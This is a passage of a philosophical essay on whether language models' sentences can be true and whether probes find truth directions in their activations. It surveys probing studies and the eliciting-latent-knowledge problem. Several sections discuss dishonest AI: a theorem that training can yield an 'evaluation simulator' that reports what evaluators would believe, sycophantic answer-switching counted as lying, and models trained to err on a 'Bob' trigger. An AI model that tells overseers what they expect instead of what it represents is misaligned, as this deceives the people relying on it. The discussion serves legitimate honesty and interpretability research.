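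Human feedback is central to their proposal. From people's comparisons of answers, developers train a second network, the reward model, to score the preferred answer higher. Training minimises

L = −E[ln σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))]

Here x is the prompt, y₁ is the answer people preferred, y₂ is the other answer, and r is the reward model's score. The function σ is the one used in the linear probe, and E is the average over all comparisons. If both answers get the same score, the loss for that pair is about 0.69. If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, the loss falls to about 0.13. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that score well. Arai and Tsugawa regard low scores as sanctions of the kind that Brandom thinks hold a practice together, and say that human preferences ground the correctness of a chatbot's sentences.

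The formula takes account of whether an answer is true only insofar as people prefer true answers. If most of the people who compare answers believe the myth that people use only 10 per cent of their brains, training will favour it, as with the slimy snakes. On the consensus theory, the myth would then be true for the chatbot, though by the schema it would still be false, because people use more than that. The theory therefore describes what the people giving feedback accept. Arai and Tsugawa themselves seem to rely on the difference between what is true and what people accept when they write that people can easily distort the truths that reach a model, since there would be nothing to distort if consensus settled what was true.

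Arai and Tsugawa could reply with a distinction they borrow from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, between how a practice looks from the inside and from the outside. An outsider sees feedback as a pattern of approval and disapproval, while the people involved treat some answers as correct. But a woman who marks the myth as false is making a claim about brains, not predicting what her colleagues will prefer, and she could make that claim even if they all disagreed. The reply therefore brings back the difference between truth and acceptance. It would be more promising to appeal to what people would agree on if they had all the evidence, but then their actual feedback would not be what made a sentence true. Arai and Tsugawa also mention systems in which models evaluate one another with no people present, and in those systems human agreement would play no part.

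Arai and Tsugawa's account of the word "true" has a similar problem. They say that when a model writes "P is true", it expresses its commitment to P. This fits "yes, that is true" but not "if it is true that the table is oak, it will be heavy", which commits nobody to the table's being oak. Brandom's account, which they describe earlier in their paper, would serve them better. It avoids the problem by treating "that is true" much like a pronoun that stands in for a whole sentence.

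### Mácha's argument that models lack propositions

Mácha distinguishes truth from acceptance. He describes two problems that might explain why models fabricate claims. The truth source problem is that training text and users' messages contain falsehoods that nobody has marked as false. The truth representation problem is that models don't internally represent propositions as things that can be true or false. He considers the second problem more important, because even a model trained only on truths could recombine them into falsehoods.

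He uses "proposition" to mean a separate unit inside the model that has a definite value, such as true, false or a probability. Developers must be able to find the unit and change it on its own, and training or design must link it to a checkable fact or a reliable substitute for one. He cites an experiment by De Cao and colleagues as evidence that current models lack such units. They corrected a model's claim that the capital of Namibia is Namibia. The model then answered "Windhoek", but it also became less likely to answer "Moscow" when asked for the capital of Russia.

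This is good evidence that the model did not store the two facts separately, but Mácha's definition is stricter than truth requires. A printed atlas can contain true and false sentences although it has no inner state that represents any of them as true. On the sentence version of the schema, the sentences a model writes can be true or false in the same way, if they have their ordinary meaning. People's beliefs might fail the test too, since it is far from clear that anyone could change one memory in a brain without disturbing others. Mácha also concedes that models represent propositions, with each one spread over many vectors, so his complaint is about how they store propositions.

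Mácha goes further when he compares models with Harry Frankfurt's bullshitter, who understands the difference between truth and falsehood but doesn't care about it. He says a model can't even be indifferent to truth, because it has no concept of it. If deflationists are right, having the concept is largely a matter of making the moves that the schema and generalisations allow, and models can make many of them. Mácha requires more, because he takes truth to be correspondence to facts and wants it to constrain what the model writes.

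The philosopher David Chalmers is more optimistic, arguing that people also give many wrong answers, that models answer consistently and correctly on many subjects, and that training rewards truth, though imperfectly. Mácha replies that a person's mistakes occur against a background of beliefs she can justify, whereas a single statistical process produces all of a model's output, true or false. He adds, following Donald Davidson, that we can credit a speaker with beliefs only if most of what she says is true by our standards, and that models' errors are too pervasive for them to meet this condition. He gives no error rate to support this claim, which is hard to reconcile with Chalmers's point that models are reliable on many subjects. His argument about a single process is also inconclusive, because such a process may still contain a state that distinguishes truths from falsehoods. Researchers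 can look for such a state in a model's activations.

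## Truth directions: looking for truth inside a model

An economist can learn whether someone thinks rain or snow is more likely tomorrow by offering her a choice between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if it snows. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that this doesn't work with a language model, because it can't collect the dollar. But researchers can read and change all of a model's activations, which they can't do with the activity in a person's brain. Since 2022, many have searched those activations for a truth direction, a direction in activation space along which true and false statements separate.

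### Probes trained on labelled sentences

An internal state that distinguishes true statements from false ones can help a language model predict text, because what a writer says next can depend on whether the last claim was true. A writer who has just said that the sun orbits the earth may go on to call this an old misconception, while one who has said that the earth orbits the sun will probably move on to the other planets. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) looked for such a state.

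They assembled 6,084 sentences on six topics. For most topics, they took a true sentence from a table of facts, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and made a false one by substituting a value from another row. They ran the sentences through OPT-6.7b and LLaMA 2-7b, two models from Meta with about 7 billion weights each, and trained a small neural network to predict from the activations whether a sentence was true. They always tested it on a topic left out of its training. Average accuracy was 71 per cent for OPT and 83 per cent for LLaMA 2. LLaMA 2's accuracy ranged from 92 per cent on cities to 69 per cent on chemical elements. The same classifier trained on vectors from the older model BERT averaged 54 per cent.

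The probe's accuracy fell to between 56 and 64 per cent, depending on the layer, on 245 sentences that OPT had generated itself. The probe classified about 70 per cent of these sentences as true, although three human judges had accepted slightly fewer than half. Azaria and Mitchell suggest that it may have classified anything plausible as true.

This probe's accuracy fell to about chance when Levinstein and Herrmann inserted "not" into the sentences. Azaria and Mitchell had tested it by hand on two negated sentences, "Humans don't need water" and "Jennifer Aniston is not an actress", and it correctly classified both as false. But a probe that classified every negated sentence as false would have done just as well.

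### Searching without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had tried to find truth without telling the probe which sentences were true. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two statements, one that answers yes and one that answers no. A probe converts the activation for each statement into a probability, p⁺ for yes and p⁻ for no. Training minimises

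L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its denial. The second term penalises uncertainty. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. If the probe assigns 0.9 to both statements, the loss is 0.64 + 0.81 = 1.45. Burns and colleagues reasoned that few features in a model other than truth would satisfy both conditions.

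Many features other than truth could meet this condition. Suppose Rosa has a definite opinion on every question. Then "Rosa would give this answer" is true of exactly one statement in each pair, so a probe that tracked Rosa's opinions perfectly would have a loss of zero. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) proves that the method does not optimise for knowledge and reports controlled experiments in which it found other features instead. Methods that ignored consistency did about as well. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) adds that the method first removes the most obvious difference between the two statements (one contains "yes" and the other "no"). The next most prominent difference need not be knowledge either.

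The loss also doesn't determine which end of the direction stands for truth. A probe that gives 0.1 to "cats are mammals" and 0.9 to its denial has the same loss as a probe that does the reverse. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) notes that researchers measure the method's accuracy with ordinary labels. The training doesn't use people's judgments about truth, but researchers need those judgments to check whether it worked.

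### Changing the model's verdict

In 2023 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark returned to labelled sentences but included negated ones in the training data. A linear probe trained on both negated and non-negated sentences about one topic also worked on other topics, and on types of sentence it had not been trained on.

They also copied activations from a model's run on one sentence into its run on another and checked whether the model's verdict changed. This showed that information about a statement's truth collects at its last token, usually the full stop. They then subtracted the average activation for false sentences from the average for true ones, and added the difference to the model's activations as it processed false sentences. The model became more likely to classify those sentences as true. So the state affects what the model does, which a probe's accuracy alone could not show.

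Some of the transfer between types of sentence was weaker than it first appears. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the probes with classifiers given only a sentence's wording. Within most of the data sets, these classifiers do no better than chance, so the probes must have used something else. But a wording classifier trained on sentences of the form "x is larger than y" got every sentence of the form "x is smaller than y" wrong. It had presumably learned to classify a sentence as true if the larger number comes first. On the same test, Marks and Tegmark's probe scored 0.07 with the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2 and 0.55 with the 70-billion-weight version. *How High Is 0.6?* correctly counts both scores as better than the wording classifier's, but 0.55 is about what guessing would achieve.

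### Why a probe reverses on "not"

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure on negated sentences by proposing two directions instead of one. They approximate the activation for a statement as

a = m + τg + τpq

Here m is the average activation for the topic. The number τ is 1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false, and p is 1 if the statement is affirmative and −1 if it is negated. The vector g points from false to true for every statement. The vector q points from false to true for affirmative statements, but from true to false for negated ones.

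If all the training sentences are affirmative, p is always 1 and the activations differ by τ(g + q). A probe trained on them will therefore point along g + q. Once we subtract m, its scores are

- for affirmative sentences, τ(g + q) · (g + q) = τ|g + q|²
- for negated sentences, τ(g − q) · (g + q) = τ(|g|² − |q|²)

An affirmative sentence always gets a score with the right sign, but a negated sentence does only if g is longer than q. If q is longer, the probe classifies true negated sentences as false and false ones as true. If the two are equally long, every negated sentence scores zero, so the probe can't separate the true ones from the false ones.

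To see this in numbers, let m = (0, 0), g = (1, 0) and q = (0, 2):

| Sentence | τ | p | Activation | Score along g + q | Score along g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Spain | −1 | 1 | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Spain | 1 | −1 | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The direction q puts "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" on the same side. It separates sentences by whether they would be true without the "not", which here depends on whether Paris and France are associated.

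Bürger and colleagues estimated both directions in Llama 3 8B from affirmative and negated statements, with equal numbers from each topic. They measured separation by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect direction scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a direction that ranks every false statement above every true one scores 0. The general direction g scored 0.98 on affirmative and negated statements together. They found similar pairs of directions in models from Google and Mistral. They also tested their classifier on role-played conversations, such as an estate agent hiding a termite problem from a buyer. It correctly classified 94 per cent of 49 clear lies and 55 clear honest answers, while an ordinary linear probe averaged 79 per cent.

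The two directions vary from layer to layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on affirmative sentences about cities gave almost perfectly reversed answers on negated ones. At layer 7, q accounted for about 38 per cent of the variation related to truth and g for about 10 per cent, which would make q roughly twice as long as g, as in the table. The two were about equal at layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied. In later layers g dominated and the probes classified negated sentences well. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the pair of directions belongs to a transitional stage in the model's processing. This fits the idea that early layers represent which things go together and later ones incorporate the effect of "not".

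### Tests across topics, wording and tasks

Tests in 2025 gave mixed results on whether one direction also works for other kinds of truth. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), Yuntai Bao and colleagues suggested that success with negation depends more on the model than on the probe. Poulis and colleagues report that Bao's probes transferred well between logical variants of a sentence but less well to general quizzes. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), Waïss Azizian and colleagues probed three models for the correctness of their own answers. The directions for different tasks were mostly close to perpendicular, and probes generally failed on tasks they had not been trained on. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), Patrick Haller and colleagues altered the test statements and found that the probes depended on superficial resemblance to familiar text.

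Poulis and colleagues varied the difficulty instead. A probe trained on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" transferred well to negated sentences and to pairs of facts joined by "and". It did much worse on sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. The model partly encoded the information, since a probe trained on those sentences scored 0.82, but a probe trained to check lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on lists of five. The separation between true and false statements also broke down in arithmetic as the number of operations rose from one to three. Adding "Is the following correct?" before each sentence made the direction for simple facts almost perpendicular to the one found without the question.

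*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to reconcile these results. It proposes that models have many truth directions, some of which work for nearly every subject and others for only one. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any of five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) worked on the other four, but these probes scored only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying. A probe trained on all of these kinds of truth and lying together did well on each, so there was a general direction that the narrower probes had missed.

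One kind of lying was sycophantic. The researchers asked the model a science question, then asked it again after adding that the user was an expert who preferred a different answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. This label is debatable, because a person who changed her answer after hearing from an expert might have changed her mind. If the model did something similar, a good truth probe should not have flagged it. However, there is some evidence that training contributes to the difference. Probes trained on other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in versions of the model from before post-training, compared with 0.62 afterwards.

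In the other kind, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement counted as the lie. The score was 0.55, but a probe that tracked truth should have scored close to 0, and one that tracked compliance with the prompt should have scored close to 1.

Ying and colleagues also tested whether the directions affect what a model does. They adjusted Llama 8B's activations along each direction and measured the probability it gave to the correct answers to 1,024 factual questions, compared with wrong answers of the same type. Directions specific to one subject improved the ratio by about 5 per cent on average, while the general direction worsened it by about 7 per cent. These effects are small and changed the model's confidence more than its choice of answer. They suggest that the model may not use the direction that most resembles a general representation of truth.

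*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that there is a single state. When a model has learned the answer to a question, the signal that probes detect comes mainly from the link between question and answer. When it has not, the signal comes from patterns in the generated answer, so a probe may be detecting the answer's plausibility rather than its truth.

As of October 2026, experiments have found states in several open models that separate simple true factual statements from false ones, including negated statements, and changing some of these states changes the output. Nobody has shown that a single state separates true from false on every subject and also guides what the model writes. Most of these experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones, and Poulis and colleagues leave open whether their findings hold for larger models or for models trained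 to reason before answering.

### Truth and what people accept

A probe that classifies every test sentence correctly might still not have found truth. Suppose every true sentence in the data is also widely believed, and every false one is widely rejected. The labels for "true" and "widely believed" are then identical, so training on either produces the same probe. Philosophers call two properties coextensive if they apply to exactly the same things, and this is the coextension problem. The same problem arises with "what experts would say" and "what would appear in a reference book."

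The way researchers build their data makes the problem worse. For one of their topics, Azaria and Mitchell asked ChatGPT for scientific facts "that are well known to humans". Two people checked the results, and the researchers dropped 48 that either person questioned. This was sensible because a probe needs clean labels, but it also removed the sentences on which truth and general opinion were most likely to differ. In Ying and colleagues' data, an ethical statement counts as true if it describes behaviour that people generally recognise as ethical. Their fictional truths include "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor", so a probe that works as well on these as it does on chemistry has not picked out the sentences that match the physical world. The sentences labelled true are all ones that a well-informed person would agree with.

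Researchers can rule out some of the alternatives. "The Earth is flat" appears often in text, yet Azaria and Mitchell's probe gave it only a 0.03 probability of being true, which counts against the probe having tracked how common a sentence is. Testing a probe on popular myths, such as the claim that we use only 10 per cent of our brains, could separate truth from general belief. Separating truth from expert opinion is much harder, because it requires sentences that experts are wrong about, and nobody can label those correctly today. Researchers could train a model only on text from before some date and test its probe on later scientific discoveries, but the model might contain no information about them.

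### The direct translator and the human simulator

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described a similar problem in a 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI system to report what it knows about things people cannot check. They imagined a system that guards a diamond in a vault. People watch the vault through a camera and train the system to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" by rewarding answers they judge correct.

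This training could produce either of two systems. The direct translator answers from its own information about the vault. The human simulator works out what a person watching the camera would believe and gives that as its answer. As long as the camera shows what is there, the two give the same answers and earn the same reward. If a thief takes the diamond and tapes a photograph of it over the lens, the direct translator says the diamond is gone, while the human simulator says it is still there.

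Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned this into a theorem. They use the name "evaluation simulator", since the evaluator need not be a person. An honest system, by their definition, gives the answer that is most probable according to its own information. The theorem assumes that

- the reward depends on whether the system's answer matches the evaluator's best guess;
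- the evaluator makes no mistakes during training, but would make some in situations outside it;
- the training procedure is indifferent between systems that perform equally well in training.

The procedure may therefore produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest system, because both earn full reward throughout training and so the reward doesn't favor either. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, giving the evaluator's answer earns more reward than giving the honest one, and every sufficiently capable system will be an evaluation simulator.

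The first theorem shows that dishonesty is possible, but not that it is likely. Its third assumption is also questionable, because real training procedures favour some solutions over others that perform equally well. If they favoured honesty, the theorem would not apply, but nobody has shown that they do. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the developers and the system divide the world into the same variables. If none of a system's states matched a human concept of a table, it would be unclear what counts as an honest answer about tables.

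The theorem covers methods that judge a system only by its behaviour, so Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to provide feedback. This is reasonable, but the probe also has to be trained. If it is trained on sentences that people can check, it might pick out the state that a direct translator would use or a state that predicts people's judgments. Either state would fit those sentences equally well.

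### Whether verification depends on ordinary criteria

A defender of criteria can draw a more general conclusion from these experiments:

1. Researchers can verify that a state represents truth only by comparing it with sentences that someone has sorted into true and false.
2. People sort the sentences by the ordinary criteria for each subject, such as consulting an atlas about cities.
3. So verifying a representation of truth presupposes a practice in which people already use "true" correctly.

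The first step holds even for contrast-consistent search, because researchers need labels to measure its accuracy. The second describes what Azaria and Mitchell did, including having three judges use web searches to check the sentences OPT had written. The conclusion seems correct, but it concerns how researchers find out what a state represents. It does not follow that the practice makes the state represent truth. People first judged thermometers by what felt hot and cold, yet thermometers measure temperature, and people even learned from them that those feelings were sometimes wrong.

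The comparison with thermometers is limited, however, because physicists later developed a theory of what temperature is, which gave them a standard independent of anyone's feelings. If deflationists are right, there will never be such a theory of truth, so people who want to correct the labels for sentences about cities have to find out more about cities.

One reply to the argument appeals to interventions. Marks and Tegmark changed a state inside the model and its verdicts changed too, which shows that the model itself distinguishes the two groups of sentences, regardless of how people label them. This does not settle what the distinction is, because changing a state that meant "people would accept this" could change the verdicts in the same way. Ying and colleagues also relied on people's verified answers to decide whether an intervention had made the model more or less truthful.

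It would be stronger evidence if further investigation regularly showed that a probe was right where the people who labelled its data were wrong, since such a probe could hardly be simulating those people. The closest results so far fall short of this. In 2024 Alex Mallen and colleagues trained models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, and found that probes could often still recover the right answer. The probes were therefore not just predicting the models' output, but the researchers already knew the right answers.

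Azaria and Mitchell give an example of a doubtful label. All three judges marked "Lima gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day" as false, although it is true in winter. Azaria and Mitchell don't report how the probe classified this sentence, and because it classified most of OPT's sentences as true, getting this one right would prove little. If a better probe classified this sentence as true and similar false ones as false, and did the same for many other sentences that the judges got wrong, that would be good evidence that it tracked something other than the judges' opinions. Somebody would still have to check Lima's sunshine records to establish that the probe had classified the Lima sentence correctly.

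## Whether a model's claim needs a verified representation behind it

A user who asks a chatbot how much sunshine Lima gets sees only the reply. Researchers have searched for the relevant internal states in some models and on some subjects. If a sentence counted as a claim about Lima only after someone had verified a representation behind it, very little of what chatbots write would count. ("Claim" here means a sentence that can be true or false, whether or not anybody vouches for it.)

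The table sorts some cases by whether the speaker uses words correctly and whether anyone has verified a representation.

| | Verified representation | No verified representation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct use | Othello-GPT, which makes legal moves and tracks the board | Block's machine, which answers from a list; a memorised quiz answer; a human speaker |
| Incorrect use | A model whose activations encode the right answer while its output is wrong | A program that calls chairs "tables" and that nobody has examined |

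Both accounts credit Othello-GPT with something, and neither has reason to credit the program that calls chairs "tables". They disagree about the other cases. Three of these share a cell despite an important difference. The human speaker probably has a representation of tables, though nobody has looked for one in her brain, whereas anyone who opened Block's machine would find that it has none.

### The machine with a list of conversations

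In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses by looking up recorded conversations. People could type only finitely many conversations in an hour, because English has finitely many words. A large team of programmers picks out the ones in which the second party always replies sensibly and records them on tape. When a user types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the user's reply, it looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

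The machine would write about tables as well as Aunt Bertha does, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". He compares it to Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once by repeating each one's moves against the other, so the brilliance of his games comes from them.

This fits a representation-based account, since nothing in the machine stands for tables. But if the machine, like the furniture shop's chatbot, types that a table will bear 100 kilos when the table won't, its sentence is false and so must be about the table. The best explanation is that the programmers' words kept their meaning on the tape, as Rachel Carson's words do in a photocopy. A defender of the account who accepts this explanation must concede that a sentence can be about tables even if the system that produces it has no representation of them. The defender can still hold that the machine itself means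 nothing by the sentence.

A criteria-based account seems to imply that the machine has mastered the word. Hanoch Ben-Yami resists this conclusion in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005). He agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour shows this, whatever its inner processes are like. He cites Wittgenstein's view that, as far as psychology is concerned, there may be chaos inside. A defender of this position could point out that people who never heard the user's question wrote every answer in advance. This is a public fact, since the programmers could tell us, but the user cannot notice it during the conversation. The defender therefore has to count a sentence's origin among the criteria, along with how well it fits the exchange.

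Block's conclusion is weaker than the demand for a verified representation. He imagines Martians who write for our journals and enjoy our films, but whose minds work very differently from ours. He thinks it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent, because many kinds of process can produce intelligent behaviour, though some, such as searching through a tape, cannot. Finding the tape is therefore like finding that a table on a stage is painted card. It defeats a judgment that we had good grounds to make, but it does not mean we should have withheld that judgment until we had looked.

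### Why the size of the list matters

Block considers the objection that his machine could not exist. He supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) gets 10⁴⁰⁰ entries for conversations of only 100 words with a vocabulary of 10,000. It proposes a measure of intelligence that, for a list of m entries of b bits each, equals

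log₂ m / (m × b)

A list of 1,024 entries of 10 bits each scores 10/10,240, or about 0.001, and longer lists score even lower.

Block replies that his machine need only be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly. That reply succeeds against the definition, but physical limits are still evidence about what actual chatbots are doing. A system of limited size that converses sensibly about endlessly varied subjects cannot be reading its replies from a complete list, and we can know this without examining its internals.

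A language model might still combine a partial list of conversations with some tricks. Block suggests such a hybrid, with a modest store of conversations and the methods of ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and asking about them. Millière and Buckner's null hypothesis in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) is that a language model resembles Block's machine. They find that models have far exceeded critics' predictions, but that rejecting the hypothesis still depends on studying how models learn and what happens inside them.

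### Memorised answers

Suppose a quiz asks for 12 × 12 and a model answers "144" because the question and answer appeared together in its training text. Yetman points out that a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 cannot give the answer to 13 × 12. A child may also know 12 × 12 by heart, but if she understands multiplication she can work out that 13 × 12 is 156, so having memorised one answer does not count against her.

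A criteria-based account therefore has to look beyond the single answer to what else the model can do. Teachers do the same with pupils, but a model may have memorised any questions already in circulation, so the examiner must keep inventing new ones. On a representation-based account, as Goldstein and Levinstein explain, the verdict depends on what representation requires. A memorised answer can involve a representation if carrying information is enough, but memorisation may rule this out if representation requires a robust model of the subject. That stricter requirement may also rule out representation in people when they recall telephone numbers and dates they know by rote.

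A 2023 experiment followed a model as it learned modular addition, which works like addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 is 2. The model first memorised its training examples, then learned a general method, and finally removed the memorised material. Beckmann and Queloz report that in models that make this kind of transition, internal complexity rises during memorisation and falls just as the model begins to do well on new examples. Testing the model on its training sums would not distinguish memorisation from the general method, because it gets those sums right either way. Testing it on new sums would, and so would examining the network, but only examining the network would show which method the model had found.

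### The right answer inside and the wrong one outside

The models that learned to make mistakes whenever "Bob" appeared in the prompt often still encoded the right answer. Someone who asks one of these models a question on Bob's behalf gets a false answer, and it is false even when the model encodes the right one.

A defender of criteria can still hold that the model knows the answer. Block distinguishes a disposition to act intelligently from a capacity to do so. A clever person who always pretends to be stupid has the capacity, though she never shows it. Similarly, if the model answers correctly once "Bob" is removed from the prompt, its wider behaviour shows a capacity that was not evident from its answer to the original prompt.

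The harder case is a model that never gives the right answer in any circumstances, although a probe can read it from the activations. On a criteria-based account, the model does not have the answer, even if the probe is accurate every time. This is a drawback, because developers may be able to use the hidden information. A representation-based account can recognise that information, but it should not count as a belief by Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use, since the state apparently guides nothing.

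### The argument from parity

A human speaker is the most awkward case for anyone who demands verification. Nobody has examined Nadia's brain, and nobody thinks that we must do so before deciding whether her word "table" is about tables. A representation-based account can avoid this absurdity by requiring only that she *have* a suitable state, and inferring from what she says and does that she has one. That invites an argument from parity:

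1. We credit people with knowing what "table" means on the evidence of what they say and do, without inspecting their brains.
2. Some models use the word as well as people do.
3. So to demand an inspection of the model but not of the person is a double standard.

Michael Dummett made a similar argument in 1976. If a robot behaved in the ways essential to a speaker of a language, even through an entirely different mechanism, he thought we could credit it with implicit knowledge of a theory of meaning for that language as justifiably as we could credit a person. Grzankowski finds the same assumption in a 2023 Microsoft study of GPT-4, and sums it up as the idea that tests good enough for children are good enough for language models.

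For a text-only system, the second premise is true at most of written conversation. Grzankowski's reply concerns the first premise. We never judge a child by her behaviour alone. We also know that she shares her evolutionary history with adults, and surgery and imaging have shown that children's brains work much like adults'. (We also know roughly how she learned the word, because we learned it in the same way.) This background makes it reasonable to explain her success as we would an adult's. We lack this background for a language model, which was also trained on an enormous amount of human writing.

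A model's training text gives more reason than its silicon to doubt that its answers show understanding. Grzankowski himself allows that very different materials might support intelligence, and Block's example of Martians supports this. But a model that has read what people write would often sound like someone who understands, whether or not it does. In a false-belief test, a child has to predict that someone will look for biscuits where he left them, even though another person has moved them. Suppose, with invented figures, that children who understand false beliefs pass nine times in ten and children who don't pass once in ten. If we start from even odds, a pass raises the probability that a child understands to 90 per cent. A model that lacks the understanding but has read about such tests might pass eight times in ten. If models that understand pass nine times in ten, as the children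 do, a pass raises the probability that a model understands only to about 53 per cent.

So we apply the same standard to both, but the same behaviour is weaker evidence in one case. This does not show that we have to look inside the model, because better tests might restore the strength of the evidence. Grzankowski's own example is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to answer sums by tapping his hoof. Investigators fitted him with blinkers and changed the questioner, and found that he succeeded only when the questioner knew the answer. They concluded, without examining his brain, that he was reading people's unintended cues.

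Block's machine limits what behavioural tests can show about inner processes. *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?* (2024) discusses tests meant to reveal such processes, and raises the objection that a robot with a stored list of answers could also pass a false-belief test. The objection is correct in principle. In practice, the more serious threat is a partial list, which unfamiliar questions can expose.

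Every copy of a model has the same weights, so researchers who verify a representation in one copy have verified it in all of them. This is an advantage over studying people, because examining one person doesn't verify a representation in anyone else.

### Belief, acceptance and the case for behaviour first

Some philosophers think researchers have relied too much on looking inside models. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that probes cannot distinguish belief from acceptance. They follow Michael Bratman in using "acceptance" to mean treating something as settled for the purpose of acting, even if one does not believe it.

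A removal man, for instance, may treat every table as fragile because breakages cost him money. At work he says "careful, that's fragile", wraps the legs and plans his route to avoid bumps. When a friend asks whether the same table would survive a party, he says it would be fine. His acceptance that the table is fragile depends on the stakes, whereas a belief should respond to evidence and stay the same when only the stakes change. A probe trained on his states during working hours might still find a consistent state that applied to many tables and guided what he did, and this would look like a belief that tables are fragile.

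Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers need to observe models in varied circumstances, changing their training, their instructions, the kinds of prompt they receive, the tools they can use and how much of the earlier conversation they retain. They also ask for severe tests, which a system would almost certainly fail if it lacked the ability in question. As an example of their approach, they cite a 2025 study by Jiayi Geng and colleagues, which recorded the opinions models stated and the actions they took. Both shifted after the models had debated a subject or read about it.

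They support the proposal with a parallel from neuroscience. Weakly electric fish find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in an electric field. Researchers had studied the fish with signals that covered the whole body. They realised only after watching the fish hunt that such signals mainly come from other fish, while prey produces narrow, local ones. When they tried narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

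This argument is strong against relying on a narrow set of test sentences but weaker against internal methods. Researchers could record the activations while varying the stakes, and Friedman and Duede acknowledge that such methods may produce important results. Their argument also concerns what attitude a model has rather than what its words are about. The removal man's word "table" is about tables whether he believes they are fragile or only acts as if they were.

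### One number behind sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (September 2026), Smolin and Wilder tested whether crediting a model with a belief helps to predict what it will do. They asked models to judge whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result. For each kind of problem, they took 500 cases and asked nine models for 16 responses per case: one numerical probability, two ratings on five-point scales and 13 yes-or-no decisions.

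Their hypothesis was that a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lies behind all 16 responses to a case. For a yes-or-no decision, they assumed that

logit P(yes) = α + β × logit(z), where logit(z) = ln(z / (1 − z))

α and β describe how the model responds to a particular question. Because β is positive, a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. If β is 2 and α is 1.39, for instance, the model is equally likely to say yes or no when z is one third, and says yes about 90 per cent of the time when z is 0.6.

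Smolin and Wilder estimated z from some of a model's responses and used it to predict the others. They measured success partly by how often the predictions ranked two cases in the right order, where guessing would score 0.5. Predictions for the most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and remained accurate for a kind of problem or a form of question that the researchers had not used to fit the formula. In the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90 per cent of the predictive success of all the other responses together.

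They also presented equivalent choices in three forms. One was a bet that wins two points if a player is the werewolf and loses one if he isn't, which is worth taking when the probability that he is the werewolf is above one third. The others were an instruction to act above one third and a warning that missing the werewolf is twice as bad as a false accusation, and both should lead to the same decision as the bet. Weaker models often took the bet only at a higher probability. The strongest model tested came closest to following all three versions as instructed.

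This is some evidence against mere acceptance, because the same estimated belief predicted the best models' choices as the stakes varied. But the stakes were only points and costs described in a prompt. The beliefs also varied within a model. In two models, about half the variation in the stated probabilities for a case depended on which reasoning the model had written first.

A model could also do well on these measures while being wrong, since one mistaken opinion can produce 16 consistent responses. Smolin and Wilder studied only single decisions about questions with two possible answers, and they say a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models have beliefs.

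Block's machine illustrates what such a sceptic has in mind. If the programmers had written Aunt Bertha's replies to every case, a single number would predict the machine's responses very well, but the belief would be hers. A complete list is impossible in practice, but Block describes a second machine that needs no list. It works out what a person would type by calculating the movements of all the particles in that person's body. Block thinks this machine isn't intelligent either, though he admits that the point needs discussion. A language model might similarly produce coherent answers by working out what a well-informed person would write. Smolin and Wilder's method could not distinguish that from a belief of the model's own. Internal evidence might distinguish the two if it showed that the model computed its answer from facts about the patient without first representing what a doctor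 would say.

### Dividing the work between the accounts

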